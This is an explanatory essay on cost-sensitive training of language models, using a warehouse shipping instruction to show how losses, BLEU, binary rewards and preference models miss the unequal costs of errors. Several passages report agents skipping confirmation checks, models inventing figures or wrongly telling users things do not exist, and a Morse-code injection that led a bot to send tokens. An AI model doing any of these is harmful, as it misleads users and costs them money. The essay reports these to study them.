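# Unequal costs of mistakes in generated text, and how to weight penalties for them

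## What does it mean for one mistake in a text to cost more than another?

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems whose mistakes do unequal damage. It began with classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. When a bank uses one to approve or refuse loans, lending to someone who defaults costs the bank far more than turning away someone who would have paid. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, write text instead of picking a label, so they can go wrong in many more ways. Most of their mistakes do almost no harm, but a few send goods, money or people to the wrong place.

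Take an invented case. A model reads a customer's order and writes an instruction for a warehouse:

> Send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine, by Friday. Do not stack.

Here are four faulty versions, with invented prices. They assume a clerk who has this text and nothing else to go by.

| Faulty version | What follows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Send 40 catrons to Portland, Maine" | The clerk stumbles over the word and packs the right boxes | 1 dollar |
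| "to Portland, Oregon" | The goods cross the continent and miss Friday | 400 dollars |
| "Send 400 cartons" | With 60 in stock the clerk rings up to ask; with 1,000 in stock the clerk ships them | Varies with the stock |
| "Do stack." | Towels survive the pile, glass lamps do not | Varies with the contents |

Calling the customer to check costs 2 dollars. For this clerk, the misspelling doesn't change anything that happens afterwards. The other three are consequential errors, which are mistakes that change what a reader or a machine does because of the text.

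### Who reads it, who notices, what can still be undone

The cost of an error is the loss it causes in the world, in money, health or time, after allowing for the chance that someone catches it. With d for the chance that someone catches the error in time, L for the loss if nobody does, and r for the price of putting it right when somebody does:

cost = (1 − d) × L + d × r

Suppose the trip to Oregon and back loses 500 dollars, the clerk has a 20 percent chance of noticing the error before the truck leaves, and a correction at that stage is free. Then the expected cost is 0.8 × 500 = 400 dollars, the figure in the table. If the same text goes to a dispatcher who has the customer's address on screen and catches nine such errors in ten, the cost drops to 50 dollars. If it goes to a program that prints labels without checking them, the cost is the full 500. The program may also fail to process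 "catrons", because the word is not in its list of units, and delay the whole order. So a change of reader can alter the ranking of errors as well as the cost of each one.

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on the reader. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors at a Washington museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. Each visitor saw her Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Some translations were misleading: a message about stepping on letters and signs became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often when the translation misled them, while fluent readers did as well as they did with accurate translations. Visitors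 with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed wrong meaning, the more serious fault. Only 36 of the 452 reported high proficiency and wrong answers had no consequences, so the size of the gap may be different in a workplace such as a warehouse. Its direction is hard to doubt, since the fluent visitors could check the English against the Spanish and the others mostly could not.

The harm a mistake does also depends on how easily readers notice it. "Catrons" stands out because it is not a word, but "Portland, Oregon" looks normal because it is a real city, and the better known of the two. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) had 48 people correct passages of about 350 words on paper. They found and corrected 76 percent of the spelling errors, 63 percent of the grammar errors and 39 percent of the errors of meaning. One error of meaning described a mountain's snow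 as "never building up", which is similar to the missing "not" in the shipping instruction. These people knew that the passages contained errors and had seven minutes for each, so a clerk with a truck waiting would probably do worse.

Readers sometimes miss even misspellings. Participants in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* caught between 81 and 85 percent of them, and caught fewer when the context made the word easy to predict. An unnoticed misspelling usually does no harm, unlike a wrong city, which does harm because nobody notices it.

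Even an attentive person can read past a wrong name. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who took them. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 20 such doctored questions each, mixed with 20 sound ones, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students still answered nearly half of the doctored questions as if nothing were wrong. In later experiments the researchers paid for correct answers, and the illusion shrank only a little. Earlier work that they review found that it disappears when the false name is unrelated to the story, as with Nixon. A wrong word is therefore more dangerous when it fits its surroundings, and Oregon fits "Portland" at least as well as Maine does. The clerk is also less able to catch the mistake than the students were, because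 many of them knew about Noah, while nothing in the faulty instruction mentions Maine.

Mistakes in small function words are no safer. In a user study of faulty translations, *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) compared negation errors with other grave errors, mostly whole phrases that the translation system had added. Annotators who failed to mark an added phrase as critical had generally seen it and judged it minor, whereas those who failed to mark a negation error had usually overlooked it entirely. Users' complaints won't make up for these oversights. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) found that users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning, so a company that ranked errors by how much they annoy people would put errors like "catrons" near the top.

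Someone will eventually notice that the cartons are going to the wrong Portland, but the cost of the error depends on when. On Wednesday morning, while the truck is still in the yard, a phone call can correct it. On Thursday the truck has to be diverted. By Saturday it is still possible to pay for the cartons' return, but too late to deliver them on Friday, and if the customer wanted them for a weekend fair, the sale is lost. Timing matters even more with the missing "not", because no amount of money can undo the damage once the lamps are crushed. In the formula above, r rises towards L as the hours pass and may exceed it. Detection therefore lowers the cost of an error only if it comes while some of the loss can still be prevented.

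Some mistakes cause harm that correcting the text cannot undo. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) describe a case that the Guardian reported in 2017. A Palestinian worker posted "good morning" in Arabic, a machine translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Al Sharou and Specia therefore define critical errors partly by their possible consequences, including health, safety, legal and financial harm. They also note that most people who rely on machine translation lack the language skills to spot such errors.

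### Expected cost

A price per error does not yet say how good a model is. For that one also needs to know how often each error occurs. The expected cost of a model is the probability of each error multiplied by its cost, summed over the errors:

expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

where p is the average number of times that an error occurs per text (for a rare error, in effect its probability) and c is its cost. Imagine two models that each write 1,000 shipping instructions and each make 20 errors.

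| | Misspellings | Wrong Portland | Total cost | Expected cost per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 | 1 | 19 × 1 + 1 × 400 = 419 dollars | 0.42 dollars |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 × 1 + 10 × 400 = 4,010 dollars | 4.01 dollars |

The two models make the same number of errors, but Model B's cost more than nine times as much. Calling the customer about every order, at 2 dollars a call, would cost less than using Model B's output unchecked. A third model with 200 misspellings and no wrong cities would make ten times as many errors as Model A, but those errors would cost less than half as much.

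Such ties occur with real systems. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, studied programs that read text from images, which researchers usually rank by the share of characters they get wrong. That measure gives the same penalty to "strategicallv" for "strategically" as to "ACFD" for the agency name "AGFD", though readers can repair only the first. Nguyen and Zang had a language model grade how hard each error is to notice and repair, then compared lines where a general vision-language model and an older program, EasyOCR, had made the same number of errors. On average, the vision-language models' errors were worse in Chinese and Vietnamese and milder in English, French and Spanish. These grades measure only what a reader can repair, not financial losses, so a severity scale needs further work before it can stand for money.

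A system can also use the expected-cost formula to decide what to write when it is unsure. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule for classifiers: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even if another answer is more probable. His example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains 20 dollars. If a 5,000-dollar payment has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent, approving it yields 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5,000, an average loss of 155 dollars. Refusing it loses an average of 18 dollars, so the bank should refuse the payment even though it is 95 percent likely to be legitimate.

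The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. If the customer's handwriting doesn't make clear whether the lamps may be stacked, writing "Do not stack" can be right even when the other reading is more likely, because leaving out a necessary "not" results in broken lamps, while adding an unnecessary one only wastes some floor space.

Costs must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how this can go wrong with a well-known set of loan data, whose published costs are 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for the two correct decisions. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not that person would have repaid, so refusing a good customer and refusing a defaulter must have the same cost, but the published costs are 1 and 0. The 1 is a profit forgone and the 5 is money lost, and these are measured from different starting points.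 In the shipping example, the baseline is a correct instruction, so the 400 dollars must leave out whatever the trip to Maine would have cost anyway.

In practice, often nobody can find these numbers. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, says that in most applications the costs are unknown and experts cannot easily supply them. It also says that putting a value on them is sometimes immoral, as in the diagnosis of severe disease. Companies also leave the cost of mistakes out of their calculations. In *The economic trade-offs of large language models*, Howell, Christian and colleagues (2023) worked out what a retailer saves when a model drafts replies for its customer-service staff. They multiplied the probability that an employee uses the draft by the money saved, then subtracted the cost of generating it. One of their models saved 4.47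 cents per message. The calculation explicitly omits the cost of sending a customer something false, because it assumes that employees read every draft carefully. At that rate, a single 400-dollar mistake would wipe out the savings on about 9,000 messages. The invented prices used here are no better founded than a guess by Howell and colleagues would have been, but they do include the cost of mistakes in the calculation.

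### What a model learns from

A language model works with tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model to make the actual next token in existing text more probable. They do this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the actual next token is "Maine" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss at that point is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

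The loss is the same whether the other 0.1 went to "ME", the postal abbreviation, which would cost nothing, or to "Oregon", which would name the wrong city. A 0.9 on "cartons" also gives the same loss as a 0.9 on "Maine". Next-token training does make wrong cities rarer, because it makes everything that the training text does not contain rarer, but it has no term for what those mistakes cost.

Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning. The model produces its own texts, each text receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write. The score can come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second model that scores texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out the pattern for using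 a reward model. People compare sample texts, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to produce texts that the reward model scores highly.

The reward usually comes once, after the last token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a reward model that gives the whole finished text a single number. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is zero at every step until the end, where a number between 0 and 1 records whether the model solved the task. Training then compares several attempts at the same task and favours those above the group's average. Under a strict check of this kind, the shipping instruction scores 0 whether the mistake is "catrons" or "Oregon". Unlike the next-token loss, though, a reward can be any number its designers choose, so they could make it reflect that one mistake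 costs 1 dollar and the other 400.

Whether that would work depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how bad the error is. The answer depends on the warehouse's freight bill and the customer's patience, and is the same whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

A mistake does less harm if a clerk can detect it. If the scoring program can't detect it, even a penalty weight of 400 has no effect on training, because the weight is multiplied by zero. Shang (2026) proves a version of this in *Reward Blindness* for models that turn questions into database queries. If a reward does not separate queries with a given error from queries without it, training carries no systematic signal to remove that error.

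If a wrong destination loses someone 400 dollars, the training penalty need not be 400 points. With a penalty that heavy, a model might learn to leave the destination out.

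## Which small changes to a text do the most damage?

Penalising grave errors requires a list of errors to look for. Machine translation has had one since 2021, when the yearly WMT conference held a competition in detecting critical errors. As Al Sharou and Specia recount, three professional translators checked each of 10,000 machine translations from English into Chinese, Japanese, Czech and German. *Critical error categories and examples*, by Specia, defines the five categories they used: errors in names, in numbers (with units, dates and times), in negation or sentiment, in matters of health and safety, and in "toxicity", which means hate, violence or profanity. The prompts in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) still tell language models to search for errors in these five categories.

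### Names and places

Specia gives all her examples of faulty translations in English. In one, "LG releases new smartphone" becomes "Samsung releases new smartphone". In another, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, becomes "Beautiful Pichai", because *sundar* means "beautiful" in Hindi. The guidelines call both errors critical, but the first is more dangerous because nothing in the sentence suggests that the phone is LG's, whereas anyone who reads "Beautiful Pichai" can tell that something has gone wrong. "Portland, Oregon" is the same kind of error as "Samsung". The guidelines don't count a damaged name as an error if readers can still tell who or what it refers to.

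Name errors are often serious, though other errors are more common. *REBEAL* (2026) uses three collections of translations in which annotators counted name errors separately. These made up 2.6 to 14.7 percent of the errors in the human reference translations. The share was highest for Hebrew into English, where it reached 16.5 percent in machine output. Annotators graded 19 percent of the name errors as major for English into Russian, 38 percent for Hebrew into English, and all fifteen for English into Spanish. In a set of German references, they graded only one of several thousand style errors as major. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

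The names of substances cause similar trouble. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined language models' translations of two works by Galen, the ancient Greek physician. In the work full of drug ingredients, anatomical terms and very rare words, three quarters of the errors concerned terminology, and 57 of 265 errors (21.5 percent) were critical. In the other work, 5 of 170 errors (2.9 percent) were critical. A model's overall error count on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do on another.

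### Numbers, units and dates

If directions say "drive 20 kilometers" and the translation says "drive 20 miles", the driver goes 12 kilometres too far. Specia counts this error as critical, as well as changing a meeting from 8am to 8pm. But "Today it will be 0 Celsius!" may become "Today it will be 32 Fahrenheit!" because the two temperatures are the same. A program that only compared digits would miss the error in "20 miles" and wrongly flag "32 Fahrenheit".

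Wrong numbers are hard to notice because almost any string of digits is a possible number. A clerk who reads "400 cartons" will question it only if he or she has something to compare it with, such as the amount in stock.

Some errors in this category do very little harm. Al Sharou and Specia cite a comment telling someone that a 632-character signature is "about two and a half times what the software allows". The Arabic translation changes this to double. A reader who cuts the signature by half will still be over the limit and will have to shorten it again. The error changes what the reader does, so it fits the definition of a consequential error, but fixing the signature takes only another minute. Being in the category is a reason to look at an error more closely, but the penalty still has to depend on the situation.

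### Negation and certainty

Specia's guidelines contain an example similar to the shipping instruction that lost its "not", in which "Don't buy this product!" becomes "Do buy this product!" Sentences like these are easy to reverse because the negation is in one short word, and the sentence is still grammatical without it.

A translation can also reverse a message without changing a negation. One reviewer "would strongly recommend throwing this product in your garbage". The translation turns "garbage" into "basket", which in an online shop means buying the product. Dropping only "strongly" would be a minor error, since the review would still tell readers to throw the product away.

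The same category covers changes in certainty. Rendering "possibly" as "with certainty" is a critical error because readers may act on a claim they would otherwise have checked. Changing "I never said this" to "I did not say this" weakens the statement but is acceptable because the main meaning survives. Annotators have to use their own judgement for cases between these two.

### Safety and abuse

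In one example of a safety error, "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" becomes "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus". Another version omits the first half, leaving "You will catch the coronavirus", with no advice on how to avoid it. Safety errors are distinguished by their consequences, and the error itself may be a wrong verb, a missing clause or a wrong dose.

One of the counterexamples is a sentence claiming that it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night. A tourist who believes the claim may be at risk, but a translation that repeats it contains no critical error, because the guidelines measure faithfulness to a source and the risk was already in the original. By the same standard, if the customer wrote "Oregon" by mistake and the model copied it, the model made no error, even though the cartons still go to the wrong state.

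The toxicity category works the same way. A translation makes a critical error if it adds an insult that wasn't in the source, as when "you're hurting the planet" becomes "may the planet kill you". The mistranslation of "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest, is this kind of error. The guidelines also count removing a swear word from an angry message as critical, but the link to harm is weaker there. A Wikipedia editor told to leave a page alone will probably understand the request without the swearing.

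### Omissions

WMT21's taxonomy has no separate category for omissions. It treats deletion, like mistranslation and invented content, as a way of committing any of its five errors. How much damage an omission does depends largely on whether it leaves a visible gap. If the shipping instruction reads "Send 40 cartons to Portland by Friday", a clerk who knows there are two Portlands can make a 2-dollar phone call to ask which one is meant. If it reads "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine. Do not stack", the text looks complete, and the clerk has no reason to ask about a deadline.

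Agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs, can also leave out steps. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the failed runs of three models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a telehealth service. In 70.3 percent of the failures the agent omitted a required action, and in 20.4 percent it called the right program with wrong details. A support program tracked customer records for these agents and, except in the telehealth tasks, blocked some forbidden actions, so the proportions might differ without it.

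These percentages don't show which fault does more harm. In many of the omissions, the agent gave up or passed the customer to human staff, who could still finish the job. When an agent enters the wrong details while changing a booking, someone has to notice the mistake and undo the change, if the airline allows it.

An omitted check is more worrying. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 18 models on 90,000 payment cases. Ten of the models sometimes skipped a confirmation step at checkout, with shortfalls of between 0.01 and 5.45 percent, although they completed nearly all the payments correctly. Skipping the step does no harm if the payment is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has lost a chance to catch the error. In the cost formula, d then falls, which raises the cost of the same wrong amount.

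### Do people agree on what is critical?

The WMT21 translators often disagreed about which errors were critical, and it was unclear whether the task or their understanding of it was at fault. Al Sharou and Specia therefore ran a smaller study with more guidance. They picked 100 English sentences from the same set of Wikipedia user comments. Half contained features that are hard for machines, such as misspellings, abbreviations and odd punctuation, and the selection also included offensive language. Google Translate, Bing and Systran translated the sentences into Chinese, Italian and Arabic.

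For each language, three translators, all native speakers, marked whether a sentence contained a critical error and, if so, the type of the first one. The researchers had added two types to the original five, one for wrong instructions and one for any other critical change of meaning. The table gives agreement as kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

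| | Chinese | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked critical, out of 100 (average) | 28 | 31 | 50 |
| Of these, toxicity | 16.3 | 24.3 | 38.7 |
| Of these, names, numbers and negation together | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Agreement on whether there is a critical error | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Agreement on its type | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The translators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a critical error, but less well on the type of error. This pattern is better than the reverse for a training penalty based on severity rather than type.

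Most of what the annotators agreed about was abuse, though. Wrong names, numbers and negations, the errors that matter most in a warehouse, were rare, so the study shows little about how well people recognise them. Agreement on these types was often close to zero, partly because there were so few cases. If one annotator marks a single sentence out of 100 as a name error and the other marks none, the kappa for names is −0.005, a value that appears repeatedly in the results. The researchers also chose many of the sentences for their difficulty, so the 50 percent for Arabic does not mean that half of all Arabic translations contain critical errors.

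Training improved agreement between annotators. In Italian and Arabic, the annotator who attended a training session and the one who asked for clarification agreed at 0.91 and 0.84. Pairs that included the annotator with only the written guidelines scored between 0.64 and 0.70. Two of the Chinese annotators treated any sentence that looked like a command as an "instruction" and put its errors in that category. Others doubted the purpose of the exercise and marked grammar and style errors as critical, against the guidelines.

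People also disagree about where an error is. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marked the span of words containing each error. The overlap between their markings was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical. They agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, which matter less.

### When the reader is a program

An agent acts by sending tool calls, which are requests made up of a program's name and a set of values, or arguments. The shipping order might become `ship(quantity=40, city="Portland", state="ME")`. If the model writes "OR" instead of "ME", the call is still valid, and there is no clerk to notice the mistake.

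Models use wrong values more often than they make most other mistakes. In the tests in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters got 91.2 percent of its calls right. Wrong values accounted for nearly half of the faulty calls, or 4.1 percent of all calls. *Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a system for generating tool-use scenarios, reports a similar pattern. Among 360 records with faulty arguments, the main fault was a wrong value in 223, a wrong format in 35 and a wrong argument name in 11. A receiving program can reject a misnamed argument or a badly formed date, but it can't detect a valid value that is wrong, such as another state when the customer meant Maine.

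In some programs, a single punctuation mark can change the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent queries to a commercial service that searches for people by job level and company size. A query for "vp" and "51,200", meaning vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, returned 28,417 people. With a hyphen in place of the comma, the service ignored the company size and returned 160,884, the same number as for a query with no size. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned none. The service showed no error message in either case.

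Li and colleagues then had twelve language models use such services for ordinary tasks. The models noticed the failure in 12 percent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 percent they told the user that the thing they were looking for did not exist, and in 12 percent they made up a figure. When the researchers added the list of accepted words to the machine-readable description of the service, failures of this kind fell from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. All four researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose gateway carried the test calls. The person-search example doesn't depend on their statistics, however, because it shows directly that the program distinguishes "51-200" from "51,200", which a clerk might take to mean the same thing.

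When an intermediate value is wrong, later steps build on it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took nine workflows from online commerce and replaced one intermediate result with something plausible but false, such as a neighbouring product category, a similar but different entity or the next numerical range. Ten models then continued the workflows. Across 167 cases, they completed roughly half as many tasks as they did with the correct value. An explicit error message did less damage than a plausible wrong value. The researchers planted the errors, so the results measure the effect of a wrong value, not how often one occurs.

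In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested twelve models as agents making tiny real payments. Each model bought data from simulated sellers in 80 tasks. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures involved a payment or budget error, or about one in eight of all runs. The most common errors were paying twice for the same item and paying above the listed price, which occurred in 55 runs each. When a seller requested a second payment for something the model had already bought, models paid in 52 of 108 cases. The amount and account in such a payment match the seller's request, and only the earlier receipt shows that the model should not have paid.

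The average combines models that performed very differently. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The average also includes 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. Those tasks accounted for 107 of the 175 failures, so a company dealing with honest suppliers should see fewer. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service it used to test the models.

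### A gift of 52 million tokens

In February 2026, a cryptocurrency-trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away everything it held of one coin after a stranger on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the agent sent him roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put the value at roughly $250,000 and the amount at 1,000 times what the agent had intended to send.

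Accounts differ on what went wrong. HODL FM reported an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three places. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) blamed a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so it mistook its entire holdings for a recent purchase. The decimal theory explains the factor of a thousand, but it would be a coincidence if the resulting amount equaled everything the agent owned, which the crash explains better. There is little reporting to support either explanation, but in both the agent issued a valid transfer with one wrong quantity.

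The size of the loss is uncertain too. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reported that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about 40,000 dollars. A coin that few people trade may sell for much less than its quoted value, so 450,000 dollars is probably too high for L in the cost formula. Even 40,000 dollars is more than a hundred times what the man asked for.

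The agent was able to move its whole balance in a single transfer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes checking each payment against a fixed cap or a list of permitted recipients. Such a check could flag the transfer without anyone needing to know why the agent made it.

The same work describes a theft in which the generated text may have contained no errors. An attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to decode it and pass it to a bot with access to a crypto wallet. The bot sent the attacker tokens worth about 150,000 dollars. The damage came from treating the decoded message as an order, so if Grok decoded it correctly, a score based only on accuracy would have included no penalty.

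### Small changes in fluent text

The costly errors in the shipping instruction and the guidelines mostly alter very little of the text. Some harmless changes alter much more.

| Change | How much of the text changes | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| "cartons" to "catrons" | Two letters swap places | Packs the right boxes |
| "8am" to "8pm" | One letter | Misses the meeting |
| "40" to "400" | One digit | May ship ten times too much |
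| "Do not stack" to "Do stack" | One short word | Crushes the lamps |
| "0 Celsius" to "32 Fahrenheit" | The number and the unit | Wears the same coat |

If these changes were ranked by the number of characters changed, the temperature would be at the top and the meeting near the bottom. The three harmful changes also leave a sentence that reads as well as the correct one, so a reader has to compare it with something else to find the error. Even professionals sometimes skip that comparison. Al Sharou and Specia traced some of the disagreements in their study to translators who had read only the translation because it sounded fluent.

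## Why does a reward that counts all errors alike fail, and when is it good enough?

Training makes a model more careful about destinations than about spelling if a wrong destination lowers its score more than a misspelling does. Most common training signals don't penalize the wrong destination more.

### Next-token loss

Giving the correct word a probability of 0.9 produces the same loss, 0.105, whether the word is "cartons" or "Maine". But if the remaining 0.1 goes to "Oregon" instead of "Maine", the expected cost is 0.1 × 400 = 40 dollars, compared with 10 cents if it goes to "catrons" instead of "cartons".

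The loss also affects which improvements training makes first. Suppose a model can improve either its spelling of "cartons" or its choice of state, but not both:

| Improvement | Fall in loss | Fall in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "cartons" from 0.5 to 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 dollars |
| "Maine" from 0.9 to 0.99 | ln(0.99/0.9) = 0.10 | 0.09 × 400 = 36 dollars |

Better spelling reduces the loss six times as much, although the better choice of state would save ninety times as much money.

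Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, point to another weakness. In next-token training the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own output. If it wrongly writes "Oregon", it may then add an Oregon postcode, and the training loss never covered continuing from a mistake.

### Word overlap

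Researchers in machine translation have long scored a text by how many words it shares with a reference text written by a person. In a text of twenty words, one wrong word still leaves 95 percent of them matching. The best-known score of this kind, BLEU, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the shipping instruction gets these scores:

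| Version | BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Send 40 catrons to Portland, Maine, by Friday. Do not stack." | 0.74 | 1 dollar |
| "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Oregon, by Friday. Do not stack." | 0.70 | 400 dollars |
| "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine, by Friday. Do stack." | 0.82 | Varies with the contents |
| "By Friday, send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine. Do not stack." | 0.64 | Nothing |

The wrong state scores slightly lower than the misspelling because it is nearer the middle of the text, where it breaks more four-word sequences. The instruction that may crush the lamps has the highest score, and the only correct one has the lowest. BLEU was meant to compare systems over many sentences, where these accidents partly cancel out, but a reward has to score one text at a time.

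Ramos and colleagues trained an English-to-German translation model with a word-by-word version of BLEU as the reward. The model's score on COMET22, a separate measure of quality, went from 87.18 to 87.15. With a reward based on xCOMET, a program that marks error spans and grades their severity, the score rose to 88.27. COMET22 and xCOMET are related programs, which may have inflated the second result, but this doesn't affect the finding that BLEU didn't help.

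### Right-or-wrong rewards

A strict check gives the misspelling and the wrong state the same reward, zero. Imagine a policy that writes the correct instruction 88 percent of the time, "catrons" 10 percent and "Oregon" 2 percent. If each whole text counts as a single choice, basic reinforcement learning changes the model's preference for a text y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the text's probability and r(y) its reward. The average reward here is 0.88. The push against "catrons" is 0.10 × (0 − 0.88) = −0.088, and the push against "Oregon" is 0.02 × (0 − 0.88) = −0.018. Training works five times as hard against the misspelling because it is five times as common. Yet misspellings cost this policy 10 cents per instruction on average, and wrong states cost it 8 dollars.

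On difficult orders, this reward can provide no training signal. If a model makes eight attempts, five with a misspelling and three with the wrong state, all eight get zero and none is above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the five that were nearly right.

Subtracting one point per error would separate good texts from very bad ones, but it would rank an instruction with three misspellings, which cost 3 dollars, below one whose only error is "Oregon". Ramos and colleagues show a similar case, in which two translations both received a quality score of 70, although one had several scattered minor errors and the other had major errors that could keep readers from understanding it.

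### Preferences between two texts

A reward model trained on human choices looks more promising, since raters presumably dislike a wrong destination more than a misspelling. Whether the reward model picks this up depends on how it turns choices into scores. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every text has a score r and that raters prefer text A to text B with probability

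P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, by minimising −ln P over all the comparisons. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note, adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the gaps between scores carry information. Solving the formula for the gap gives

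r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 90 percent of raters prefer A, the reward gap between A and B is 2.2; at 99 percent it is 4.6, and at 99.9 percent it is 6.9. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, not how much they would lose by getting B. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected text in both cases, so the formula treats the corrections as equally important.

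*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters prefer one text to another 100 percent of the time, the formula makes the gap between them infinite. Suppose raters always prefer the correct instruction to both faulty ones, and always prefer "catrons" to "Oregon". Their choices establish the order of the three texts, but every gap is infinite, so the data don't show that one mistake costs 400 times as much as the other.

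Real reward models do produce finite gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that developers regularise the models, keeping their scores from becoming extreme, so the models fit the raters' choices imperfectly. The size of a gap then depends partly on how strongly the developers regularised, which the warehouse's freight bill does not affect.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023), a popular method, skips the reward model and puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. The score is β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the model before training and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. Here an infinite gap means the rejected text should have a probability of zero, however large β is. That would be desirable for the wrong state, "Oregon", but the method treats the misspelling "catrons" the same way. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline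 Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that right and wrong solutions in mathematics have many tokens in common, so penalizing the wrong one too heavily can make the model worse overall. Similarly, the instruction with the wrong state shares ten of its eleven words with the correct one.

Inconsistent raters produce finite gaps too, but these can be larger for the less serious mistake. Shafto's proofreaders noticed 76 percent of spelling mistakes and 39 percent of mistakes in meaning. If raters noticed mistakes at the same rates and otherwise chose at random, they would prefer the correct instruction to the one with "catrons" 88 percent of the time and to the one with "Oregon" about 70 percent. The gaps would be 2.0 and 0.8, so the reward model would penalise the misspelling more than twice as heavily as the wrong state. People who see two versions side by side will notice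 more than a proofreader does, but without the customer's order they can't tell which Portland is right.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that even a better algorithm could not reliably extract the costs from the same comparisons. The warehouse example can illustrate their proof. Model A sometimes misspells "cartons" but always gets the state right. Model B spells perfectly but sometimes writes the wrong state. One company employs a clerk who reads past misspellings and rarely notices a wrong state, so it should choose Model A. Another has a label-printing program that rejects any order with an unknown word, and a dispatcher who catches nearly every wrong state, so it should choose Model B. Both companies prefer the correct text to either faulty version, so they supply identical comparisons. An algorithm that uses only those comparisons will recommend the same model to both companies, which will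 be the wrong model for one of them.

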